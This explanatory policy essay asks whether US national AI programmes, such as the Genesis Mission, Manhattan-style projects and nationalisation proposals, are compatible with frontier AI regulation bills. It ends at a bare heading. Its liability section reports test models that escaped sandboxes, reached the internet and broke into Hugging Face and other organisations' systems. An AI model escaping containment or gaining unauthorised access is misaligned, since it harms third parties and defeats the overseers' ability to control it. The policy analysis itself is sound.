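# Are national government programmes for advanced AI compatible with regulating AI?

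## What is a government programme for advanced AI, and what is regulation?

Governments help to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by funding research, providing computers, buying products or employing the people who do the work. They also restrict its developers through rules that a public authority enforces. Both activities now centre on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In the United States, these models come from private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some people want the government to fund, lead or own this work, while others want companies to keep doing it under legal limits. Many want some of each, and they disagree about whether one state can do both.

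A national programme is any organised government effort to advance AI development with public money, computing power, contracts or staff. Regulation means binding rules on developers, with a public authority to enforce them. Voluntary company promises, even those made at the White House, are not regulation in this sense. Both terms cover a wide range of measures, and people who argue about them often have opposite ends of the range in mind.

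### Ways for a state to help build AI

The mildest form of government programme is the research grant. Access to public compute, the government-provided chips and data centres that train and run AI models, is a similar grant in kind for researchers who could not afford their own. The Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme for AI in science, mostly provides support of this kind. The department announced the first nearly 300 research projects it had selected in *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026).

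Large purchase contracts go further, because the government specifies what it wants made and a company that comes to depend on the money has a reason to comply. Contracts can also lead to disputes. In early 2026, the US Department of War clashed with Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 analysis in the Cairo Review, interprets the dispute as a contest over who sets the limits on use.

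A government can also buy shares. Its influence then depends more on the rights attached to the shares than on the size of the stake. A "golden share", which carries a veto over major decisions, can give it more influence than a tenth of the ordinary stock. The Trump administration already owns part of the chipmaker Intel, and in June 2026 the president showed interest in government stakes in the leading AI companies too.

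With a public laboratory, the state builds AI itself rather than funding or investing in other people's work. It hires the researchers, owns the machines and chooses the work, while private companies carry on beside it. The strongest version is a national project, in which one state-directed body does the country's most advanced AI development and companies either join it, work for it or fall behind. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended roughly this kind of programme for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks.

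Compulsion is harder to place, because a government can add it at almost any point. The main American instrument is the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that Title I lets a president make companies accept government contracts and fill them ahead of other orders. The president must first find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot get it otherwise without serious disruption to the civilian market. Title III instead encourages companies with loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies.

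The original Defense Production Act also let presidents requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953, as the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. Today's act therefore lets the president force a company to serve the state, but not take it over. Most of the act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, but they are still used. Reuters reported a new invocation on 22 October in *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

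In 2023 President Biden used this production law to supervise AI developers. His executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, relied on it to make developers of powerful models report their safety-test results and their large computing clusters.

### Ways for a state to regulate AI

Disclosure is the least demanding form of regulation for developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, by the lawyer Jonathan Tam, also lists an Illinois rule that will require yearly independent compliance audits from 2028. This goes a step beyond disclosure because an outsider checks the company's account of itself.

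Testing means that somebody examines the model as well as the paperwork, and it matters a great deal who does it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals now before Congress. The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act would leave testing to independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test a model before the developer used it, even internally.

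Under licensing, a developer needs a public authority's permission to train or release a model. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The other two bills would let the government block a dangerous model, but developers could release models without approval unless the government stepped in. This difference matters a great deal to a company whose regulator is short of staff, because under licensing its model can't be released until an official approves it.

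Liability applies after harm has occurred. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so the prospect of paying damages would partly replace inspection. Liability is not clearly stricter than licensing, because a developer might prefer a small risk of a lawsuit to waiting for a licence, or the reverse, depending on the size of the damages.

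The strictest form of regulation is a ban. *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort* (Kyler, 2026) summarises the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced. The bill would permanently outlaw superintelligence (AI that exceeds human-level intelligence) and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had safeguards in place.

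### Nationalisation and soft nationalisation

In ordinary nationalisation, the state acquires a company or its key assets and makes the decisions from then on. In soft nationalisation, the owners keep their shares, but the state gradually gains control through contracts, reporting duties, security rules and pressure. Each step can look modest on its own. Officials might station a liaison in a laboratory, then require security clearances for its researchers, then ask to approve large training runs, then ask for a seat on the board.

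A government can take extensive control of a company while private investors still own shares in it. When the US government rescued the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, a federal conservator took charge and replaced their chief executives, but private investors continued to hold and trade the shares.

The government is much more likely to take the soft route with American AI companies. Google's parent company and Meta are each worth more than a trillion dollars, and their AI teams are too entangled with the rest of the business for a government to easily buy or seize them separately. A takeover would also remove the competition that many policymakers credit for the American lead. The government rarely needs a takeover anyway, because a rule or a contract can require companies to secure their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone who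 copies them has the model) or give intelligence agencies early access.

The Cairo Review expects the process to run in stages. The first is visibility, through reporting duties and model evaluations. The second is conditional permission, in which officials gain a say over which risky models are released and to whom. The third is operational integration, with classified development work and government priority for chips and power. Outright nationalisation becomes a serious option only if those measures fall short or a crisis occurs.

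The early stages of "soft nationalisation" include reporting, testing and release approval, which are also on the scale of regulation. If every serious rule counts as a step towards state control, the term doesn't distinguish nationalisation from regulation. Drug companies, for example, need permission to sell a medicine, but nobody says that the state has half-nationalised the pharmaceutical industry.

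Purpose is a more usable way to tell a government programme from regulation. A rule that applies to every developer above a published threshold leaves each company to decide what to make and for whom. When officials choose a particular company's customers, staff or priorities, the company is doing the state's work, whoever owns the shares. Government testing before release, known as pre-release review, can be either, depending on what officials do with their access.

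### The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme

People who want a national programme for AI usually cite one of two American precedents, the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. President Trump's executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Energy Secretary Chris Wright invoked both precedents in his department's announcement, *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). The two projects had less in common than the pairing suggests. Most of the figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's 2009 comparison, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*.

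| | Manhattan Project | Apollo programme |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1942–1946 | 1960–1973 |
| Total cost, in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Share of GDP in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Share of federal spending in the peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Who ran it | US Army Corps of Engineers | NASA, a civilian agency |
| Openness | Secret, even from most of Congress | Public |
| Purpose | An atomic bomb | People on the Moon and safely back |

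Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, write that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each consumed about 0.4% of GDP annually, which they translate into $100 billion today. That share holds only for each programme's most expensive year. A government that spent $100 billion a year for a decade would spend several times what Apollo cost, even after adjusting for inflation.

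Secrecy is the difference that matters most for regulation. When members of Congress asked about the Manhattan Project, the Secretary of War discouraged them from asking questions or visiting sites. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department nearly unlimited funding without knowing what it was for. The project was originally estimated to cost about $148 million but ended up costing $2.2 billion in the money of the time. Outsiders had no way to check its spending, let alone its safety.

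Chessen and Martell prefer Apollo partly for this reason. They argue that a secret military AGI project would concentrate power, make the public more suspicious of AI and push China into a militarised race, while an open civilian programme would earn trust and spread the technology through the economy.

Their case against secrecy is stronger than their case for Apollo. The Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project and Apollo with federal energy research after the 1973 oil shock, which cost $118 billion in 2008 dollars over 35 years and which most observers judge less successful. It noted that those two programmes each had one clear goal, while energy research had several conflicting ones. It also noted that the government was the customer for the bomb and the rocket, while energy technology had to sell on the open market.

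AI looks more like energy on both counts. The programme that Chessen and Martell describe has seven objectives, including AI education, new nuclear power and diplomacy with China, and most of its benefits would have to reach people through private firms. The Manhattan model has a similar problem, because exploding a bomb shows that it works, but there is no agreed test for when somebody has built AGI.

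Neither precedent shows how a state can run a programme and regulate private competitors at the same time, because no private competitors were building atomic bombs or trying to land on the Moon. That problem arose after the war, with civilian nuclear power.

### Three meanings of "compatible"

Whether a national programme is compatible with regulation depends on what "compatible" means, and people use it in at least three ways.

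In the weakest, logical sense, the two are compatible if a person can want both without contradiction. This is usually possible. Governments both run and inspect hospitals, for example. The policies conflict only in unusual cases, such as a permanent ban on superintelligence for everyone alongside a national project to build it. A ban on private development alone would be consistent with a state monopoly. Even when the policies are consistent, people's reasons for their positions can conflict. Someone who opposes regulation because they think officials cannot judge AI models would need to explain why they want officials to run the laboratory.

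The institutional sense is more demanding because it requires one state to be able to perform both roles well. The Atomic Energy Commission is the standard example of why this might be difficult. Congress created it in 1946 to take over from the Manhattan Project and manage civilian and military nuclear work together. In 1974 Congress broke it up and created a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

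Two policies are also compatible in a political sense if pursuing one does not destroy support for the other. A president who tells voters that the country is in a race can use that to argue against any rule that slows AI development. But Chessen and Martell think that lost public trust tends to lead to over-regulation, so a secretive national project might result in harsher rules than its sponsors wanted.

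A person can think, without contradiction, that wanting both a government programme and regulation is coherent, that a well-designed state could manage both, and that in Washington as it is, talk of an AI race will defeat the regulation.

### The United States in December 2026

The federal government has a public programme in AI for science, the Genesis Mission, which does not attempt to build the country's most advanced general-purpose models. Its review of frontier models is voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order from June, set up a framework in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The order states that nothing in the section creating the framework authorises mandatory licensing. Hashim and colleagues nevertheless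 see the MONITOR Act's licensing regime as a formal version of what the administration already does in practice.

The United States has no binding federal law on frontier AI. According to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the accord that the heads of the leading companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary, and lawmakers have not agreed on what a statute should include or whether it should override state laws. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 with a Republican still in the White House. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees bipartisan openings for legislation but calls its scope and timing uncertain.

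## Why do some people want the state to lead the building of advanced AI?

The Genesis Mission leaves the most capable models to private companies, and some people think the state should do far more. Some of them want the United States to reach AGI before China. Some think that no company can protect its model weights from a foreign intelligence service, or that only a government would pay to study dangerous systems before anybody can sell them. Others distrust the companies more than they distrust the state. What they want from regulation depends on their reason.

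### Reaching AGI before China

People who make the race argument believe that AGI will give an enormous advantage to the country that gets it first, that China is trying to be that country, and that American companies might lose if the government leaves them alone. They conclude that the government should pay for the work and give it priority over other uses of the same chips and electricity.

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made this an official recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*. It asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would give the executive branch money and broad authority for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It would also direct the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX Rating", the highest priority for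 Pentagon orders under the Defense Production Act. All 12 commissioners approved the report, and they counted this among the ten most important of its 32 recommendations.

The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain, but added that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second target is harder, so a programme that aimed to match people could declare success long before one that aimed to outdo every expert.

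Commissioners then explained the idea to reporters. Jacob Helberg, who also advised the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, said that "China is racing towards AGI", as Martina and Tong (2024) reported in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*. He said the government could help by, for example, speeding up permits for data centres. Michael Kuiken told Axios that the programme would have to run through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Asked about the danger of people losing control of AGI, he said there were "definitely risks along the way" and that he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese one. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, did not think the Trump administration was "completely allergic to regulations", but he worried more about complacency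 over China.

The recommendation does not call for safety tests or limits on what the companies may build, and the only regulation Helberg mentioned was one he saw as an obstacle to remove.

The weakest premise is the one about China. The journalist Garrison Lovely called the evidence for it threadbare in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. China's 2017 national AI plan aims for world leadership by 2030, but a country can want the world's leading AI industry without running a crash programme for AGI. The policy writer Dean Ball noted in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared nowhere outside the proposal in a document of nearly 800 pages, even though one chapter covered AI competition with China in detail. He suspected that somebody had inserted the proposal to see how the public would react.

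Kuiken answered in the Axios interview that the United States should assume that China could surprise it at any time and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to find out. That is a reasonable attitude to a dangerous rival, but it means that a lack of evidence for a Chinese AGI race could never count against an American one.

Ball also explained that the priority rating would put the government first in line for every chip that Nvidia sells, for computing power in commercial data centres, for the companies' models and even for electrical transformers. He thought this came close to command-and-control power over any resource that officials considered necessary. Yet the commission had not said who would run the project or whether the leading companies would have to merge, which would require somebody to choose between their technical approaches. It also had not said whether the many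 foreign researchers at these companies could take part, or whether the public would ever get to use the result. Ball also asked how the government could run a joint project with Microsoft, Nvidia and Google while its lawyers were pursuing them for antitrust violations.

Ball suspected that the next generation of large models would disappoint. AI has since improved much faster than he expected, which makes his practical questions more urgent.

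Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a fuller argument five months before the commission reported, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to follow soon after AGI and to make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. He thinks a lead of a few months could then decide a war. He says his main claim is a prediction that officials will take charge, probably by 2027 or 2028, once they understand what is at stake, whether or not anybody thinks it wise.

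He envisions a project more like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than a seizure of private companies. Cloud providers, AI companies and the government would form a joint venture, the leading laboratories would "voluntarily" merge, Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Once the dangerous period had passed, companies would sell civilian products, much as Boeing went from making wartime bombers to making the 707 airliner.

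Aschenbrenner thinks people who propose licences and safety standards are making a category error. He accepts that regulation might suit slow AI development, but he expects AI to start automating AI research, after which the situation could change every week. Officials might have to decide on ambiguous evidence whether to delay a training run by three months, just as they learned that China had stolen the last model. No standards body works at that speed, so he wants a chain of command instead. He would involve Congress and suggests Senate confirmation for the project's leaders. He admits he isn't confident the government would be competent.

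Part of this argument has little to do with China. Aschenbrenner thinks a chief executive who controlled a superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, whereas courts, laws and military norms have long restrained the state's use of its own weapons. Critics reply that a merged project would put the same power in fewer hands.

His plan does include regulation, but for people outside the project. The United States would enforce a non-proliferation regime abroad and shut down rogue superintelligences that came from other people's careless projects. That would be about the strictest regulation imaginable. As of December 2026, the United States had not created anything like this, though his forecast covers another two years.

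### Keeping model weights from foreign spies

The security argument depends on fewer assumptions. A hostile state will eventually send its best spies to steal a leading model's weights, and a private company can't withstand that alone. The government must therefore protect the most advanced models, which requires it to be closely involved in building them.

According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the United States could set up such a programme, Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. Aschenbrenner considers security almost enough on its own to justify a government project. He wants researchers to be strictly vetted, constantly monitored and limited in their freedom to leave, and to work in secure government-style facilities, with state protection for the data centres. His argument also matters to people who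 care mainly about safety, because a company's precautions do little good if someone who takes none has a copy of its model.

It is less certain than supporters of state-led AI assume that the government would keep secrets better than companies do. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Glenn Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure and used to work on government supercomputing, asks for evidence that it would. He thinks frontier companies already guard their training sites at least as well as the state guards classified data centres. That is hard to check from outside, because companies and spies both keep their successes secret. But the Manhattan Project supports his doubt about the government. Soviet spies passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a copy in 1949.

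Even if the premises are right, they show only that companies need the state's help, not that the state should lead. A government could legally require the protections at every frontier developer, as it already does at private firms that handle nuclear material. A state that only wanted to secure model weights could therefore do so through regulation, though vetting on the scale Aschenbrenner describes might exclude many of the foreign researchers Ball worried about.

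### Building dangerous models in order to study them

Samuel Hammond wants the state to get ahead of the companies for the sake of safety. He argues that nobody understands well how powerful AI systems go wrong, and that people will learn most by building such systems and testing them under controlled conditions. He thinks the government should do this because companies build what they can sell and so won't do enough of it, and because some of the necessary experiments are too dangerous for a private body.

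The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) proposes a government project whose officials would bring the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety protocols. The government would build data centres with no connection to outside networks, so that a dangerous model could not escape onto the internet. It would also compel the companies to cooperate on safety research, let outside scientists examine the inner workings of large models, and train models for its own use.

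As an example of neglected work, he cites OpenAI's attempt to use GPT-4, its best model at the time, to explain each neuron (a small computing unit) in its much older GPT-2. GPT-4 produced good explanations for about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons.

How strictly the project treated a company would depend on the risk of its work, in a scheme that Hammond borrowed from biological laboratories:

| Tier | Kind of work | What the company must do |
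|---|---|---|
| Green | Low-risk research and products that use or extend existing models | Carry on as before |
| Orange | Models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4 | Disclose plans confidentially, accept safety tests and outside audits, keep the weights secret |
| Red | The largest and riskiest training runs | Train only in secure government data centres, under official oversight |

Hammond presents the project as an alternative to "reactive regulation". He thinks that established industries would capture an ordinary regulator and that sweeping licences would hurt open-source research without stopping criminals. But his own scheme also involves a lot of regulation. The disclosure rules would apply to every AI company under American jurisdiction, and a ban on training except in a government building is a very strict form of licensing. His real objection is to the normal process of making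 rules, with its long consultations between agencies. He would give the job to a body that also builds models, because its staff would understand what they were regulating.

The idea is attractive, but its details are out of date. Every leading model is now far beyond GPT-4, so the original orange tier would cover all of them unless officials kept raising the threshold. Cost is a bigger problem. Hammond estimated that GPT-4 cost at most $200 million to train and thought that several billion dollars would let the government see years ahead of the market. A year later, Aschenbrenner expected a single training cluster to cost more than $100 billion by 2027 or 2028. To stay years ahead of companies investing at that rate, the government would have to outspend them.

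Hammond accepts that his project might create a superintelligence by accident. He would rather find out whether it does in a secure facility, and says a frightening result could provide solid grounds for "shutting it all down". A shutdown would depend on whether officials were willing to stop after spending billions on a model. Moving the work into the government does not by itself make it safe, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven features to reduce the risks of a project under direct government control.

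### Public AI beside private companies

Other supporters of state leadership want to limit the power of private companies. The best-known American proposal is *The National Security Case for Public AI*, by the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman and the former White House official Alex Pascal (2024). The paper, published by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research centre, responds to the claim that America must leave its leading AI companies alone so that they can beat China.

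Sitaraman and Pascal argue that a few firms dominate chips and cloud computing, and that dominant firms with no regulator tend to raise prices, stifle rivals and innovate less. Companies also neglect unprofitable areas such as veterans' benefits. And a government that relies on one supplier can't easily refuse its terms. They point to Elon Musk, whose control of the satellite network Starlink let him affect the war in Ukraine. Public bodies answer to Congress, the courts and the press. Sitaraman and Pascal conclude that the state should run some AI services itself and regulate the private ones.

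By "public AI" they therefore mean two policies at once. The government would build its own data centres and cloud services, organise public data, train models on them and hire the people to do it. This public system would exist alongside private ones. The government would also regulate private AI companies in the way that American law has long regulated railways and other utilities:

- Structural separation would stop a company from owning both an essential service and the businesses that depend on it. American law once barred railways from owning the coal companies whose coal they carried, because a railway could otherwise favour its own coal. For AI, the line might run between chip makers, cloud providers and model developers.
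- Non-discrimination rules would make chip makers, cloud providers and model developers serve all customers on equal terms.
- Ownership rules would restrict foreign control.

These rules concern market structure. They would not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, so someone could support all of them and still oppose the SAFE AI Act.

Sitaraman and Pascal think that government engineers who build AI would be better at judging what companies sell. The same skill would be useful to a safety regulator. They also complain that existing public programmes aren't public enough. For example, the National AI Research Resource, a pilot scheme that gives academics access to computing power, depends partly on what the dominant companies choose to contribute.

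Lockwood thinks the plan misunderstands the industry. His main objection is that the government would have to pay leading AI researchers more than the president earns, while offering them slower work and more bureaucracy. He also sees no sense in duplicating the training of frontier models, which is "really expensive, even by government standards". The Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation already provide national computing infrastructure through contractors. Government work can also stop when Congress fails to pass a budget, whereas a private owner would not leave a data centre full of chips idle for weeks.

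He also rejects the utility comparison. A power company has to stay near its customers, while an AI company could move to a country with lighter rules.

Lockwood's points about pay and cost are strong against a public laboratory that tries to match the leading AI companies, but weaker against a modest public cloud or models for a government's own departments. He also overlooks the difference between owning a capability and renting one. Sitaraman and Pascal had warned that a contractor might withhold its products over a political disagreement, and Lockwood asked when a major technology firm had ever done so. The difference mattered in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of the week to accept the Pentagon's terms or have the Defense Production Act used against it, as Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do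 to Anthropic*.

That dispute supports the warning about dependence, but it should also worry people who want public AI for democratic reasons. Anthropic was defending its limits on military use, and a government with an equally good model of its own would not have needed the company's permission.

The idea has spread beyond Vanderbilt. In Italy the Five Star Movement, a populist party, has called for state-run AI to protect public institutions from Big Tech. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) objects that the party confuses state ownership with national control over data and security, which private Italian or European firms could also provide.

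### Taking over the companies

The most radical proposals would turn existing AI companies into public bodies. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in March 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", although he thought it unlikely, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, is more cynical about the industry's new interest in government. According to Il Foglio, he thinks companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic want the state to take on their legal liabilities and secure their finances.

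In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders argue that the government should take over the companies if investors give up on them. They say that a frontier model costs a great deal to train and loses its value within months, while free models are only a little behind. Under their plan, the research teams would become something like national laboratories under congressional oversight, and computing would become a utility with local or regional owners and strict price rules. In an earlier essay, *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026), they called public AI "complementary to direct regulation of private actors" and preferred it to a plan for the government to take shares in the companies.

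Under Schneier and Sanders's plan, investors and executives would get no generous exit payouts, researchers' pay would fall into line with the civil service, and anybody unhappy with that could leave. Lockwood identified this problem, and Schneier and Sanders mostly accept it. They say the companies' remarkable staff are a large part of their value, so a laboratory that lost those people to private rivals would be worth much less. Their plan works best if the whole industry collapses at once and researchers have nowhere better to go, but so far neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has failed.

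In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that should not belong to a few rich men. He has little faith in regulation that the companies help write. Under a bill that Anthropic drafted, he reports, regulators could block a model's release only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. Ackerman describes this as permission to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair because a threshold for blocking a product does not make smaller harms legal. But it is fair to ask why a company should help set the threshold for its own products.

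When readers took his column for a bailout plan, he published a clarification, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). He wants to pay the owners nothing, unlike France, which paid huge sums for the companies it nationalised in the 1980s. He would use the Defense Production Act, but it no longer lets presidents requisition property. The Constitution also requires just compensation when the government takes private property. Even Hegseth's narrower threat against Anthropic had an uncertain legal basis, because the act's ambiguities "cut both ways", in Rozenshtein's words.

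Parts of the left reject the idea for a different reason. The magazine Jacobin published several pieces on the subject in July 2026. *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* argues that elites could keep control of a publicly owned AI industry unless ordinary people, above all the workers whose jobs are at risk, had a say in running it. *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* goes further and treats AI as a tool for cheapening labour, whoever owns it. Several of Schneier's readers simply did not trust the present government with the technology. If Ackerman's proposal were adopted now, the companies would pass to the administration that had threatened Anthropic eight months before he wrote.

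## Why do others want the state to write rules and leave the building to companies?

Unlike Schneier and Ackerman, most supporters of regulation don't want to change who owns the AI companies. They worry that a frontier model can hurt people who never chose to use it, that money could not make up for some of that harm, and that competing companies won't slow down unless somebody makes them all do it.

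### Who pays when a model does damage

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged that the models had also got into four other public services. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) lists similar cases at other companies. Anthropic's Claude models left test environments run by outside evaluators and gained unauthorised access to three real organisations' systems. A Meta model hacked another company after a mistake in a test's setup gave it internet access.

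An externality is a cost that falls on somebody outside a deal. A company that bears only part of the cost of its accidents has too little reason to prevent them, even if its staff are conscientious. The usual remedy is to make the company liable for the damage, so that it has a reason to spend money on prevention.

Liability stops working when the damage exceeds what the company is worth, because a bankrupt company can't pay. A developer worth $100 billion would lose no more from a trillion-dollar disaster than from a $100 billion one. Senator Bernie Sanders fears a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and no court could compensate the dead. If harm of that kind is possible, the state has to examine a model before anybody can misuse it or lose control of it. This argument supports compulsory testing, and licensing when officials want the power to refuse permission.

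The incidents of 2026 were much smaller than that, and ordinary lawsuits could probably deal with them. The incidents are good evidence that developers lose control of models during tests, but the case for licensing also depends on a forecast that stronger models could cause far more harm.

### Why companies do not slow down on their own

A company that stops to test its models risks losing customers, staff and investors to one that doesn't. So every company might prefer a slower race and still not slow down. Senator Adam Schiff calls this a "collective action problem" in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, and thinks it makes voluntary promises hard to keep.

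Many people in the industry agree. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed the July statement *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging a slower pace, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. President Trump was sceptical and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports.

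His suspicion has some basis, because large companies can gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Sanders's office is suspicious for a different reason, which is that the companies said they would pause if their technology became too hard to operate safely, but they have kept racing. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an executive who asks for a slowdown and carries on feels forced to by competition or is insincere. An advantage of a binding rule is that officials don't need to know which.

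### Why this does not require a state laboratory

A public laboratory would do little about either problem if private ones kept operating. It would add a competitor to the race, and an accident with the government's model would hurt outsiders too. They might find it harder to get compensation, since governments often have legal immunities that companies lack. A state monopoly would end the race among American companies, but a rule that bound all of them could slow it without giving the government control of every advanced model.

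The argument does require officials, or people they trust, who can judge a model. Hammond thought officials would learn this best by building models themselves. Evaluators working inside the companies could learn much of it without paying for a training run, although they would see only the models that companies chose to build.

### Four bills before Congress

Three of the four main proposals would put a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. The fourth would create a separate department.

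| Bill | Regulator | What brings a developer under it | What the government could block |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Commerce Department | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, in the July version | A model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Commerce Department | Plans to release an advanced model | Any release without approval |
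| SAFE AI Act draft (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Commerce Department | Plans to use or release a frontier model | Release of a model that officials find unacceptably dangerous |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar) | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Training a system with 10²⁵ or more operations | All superintelligence, and for a time all advanced AI development |

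An operation here is a single arithmetic step in training. Lawmakers base the threshold on operations because officials can apply it before anyone knows what the model can do.

The FRONTIER Act, which began as a bipartisan bill in July, sorts developers by size and computing power. Any company that had trained, or begun to train, a model above the computing threshold would count as a frontier developer (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July version, every frontier developer would have to publish reports on its models and report safety incidents. A company with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to register with the government, publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year.

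Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. The revision would override only weaker state laws, so the federal rules would be a minimum. It would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not signed on to the changes.

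Hashim and colleagues point out that even the revised version has no binding federal safety standards. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had followed a weak plan. The government's main protection would be its emergency power, which officials could use in time only if they recognised that a catastrophe was imminent.

The MONITOR Act avoids that difficulty by making the company wait for approval. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Schiff (2026) argued for a law requiring independent monitors inside every AI company, including those that would never volunteer.

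Another bipartisan bill, the American AI Security Act, tries to limit the delays that compulsory approval can cause. It would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with one possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that a developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. However, an overworked agency might then let a dangerous model through by running out of time.

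The SAFE AI Act would go furthest in controlling how companies work. The models it covers would have to meet government safety standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's existing AI testing body, could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. Maloy, the bill's only Republican sponsor, supports it for a more modest reason. Companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework", she said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from Jacobs's office.

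The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the standards would arrive in mid-2028.

Its liability rule has a clearer use, because the Hugging Face break-in seems to be exactly the kind of unintended action against a third party that it covers. The AI Kill Switch Act, a rival bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July in response to the break-in, might not have covered it. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, but it applies only to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains.

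### The superintelligence ban

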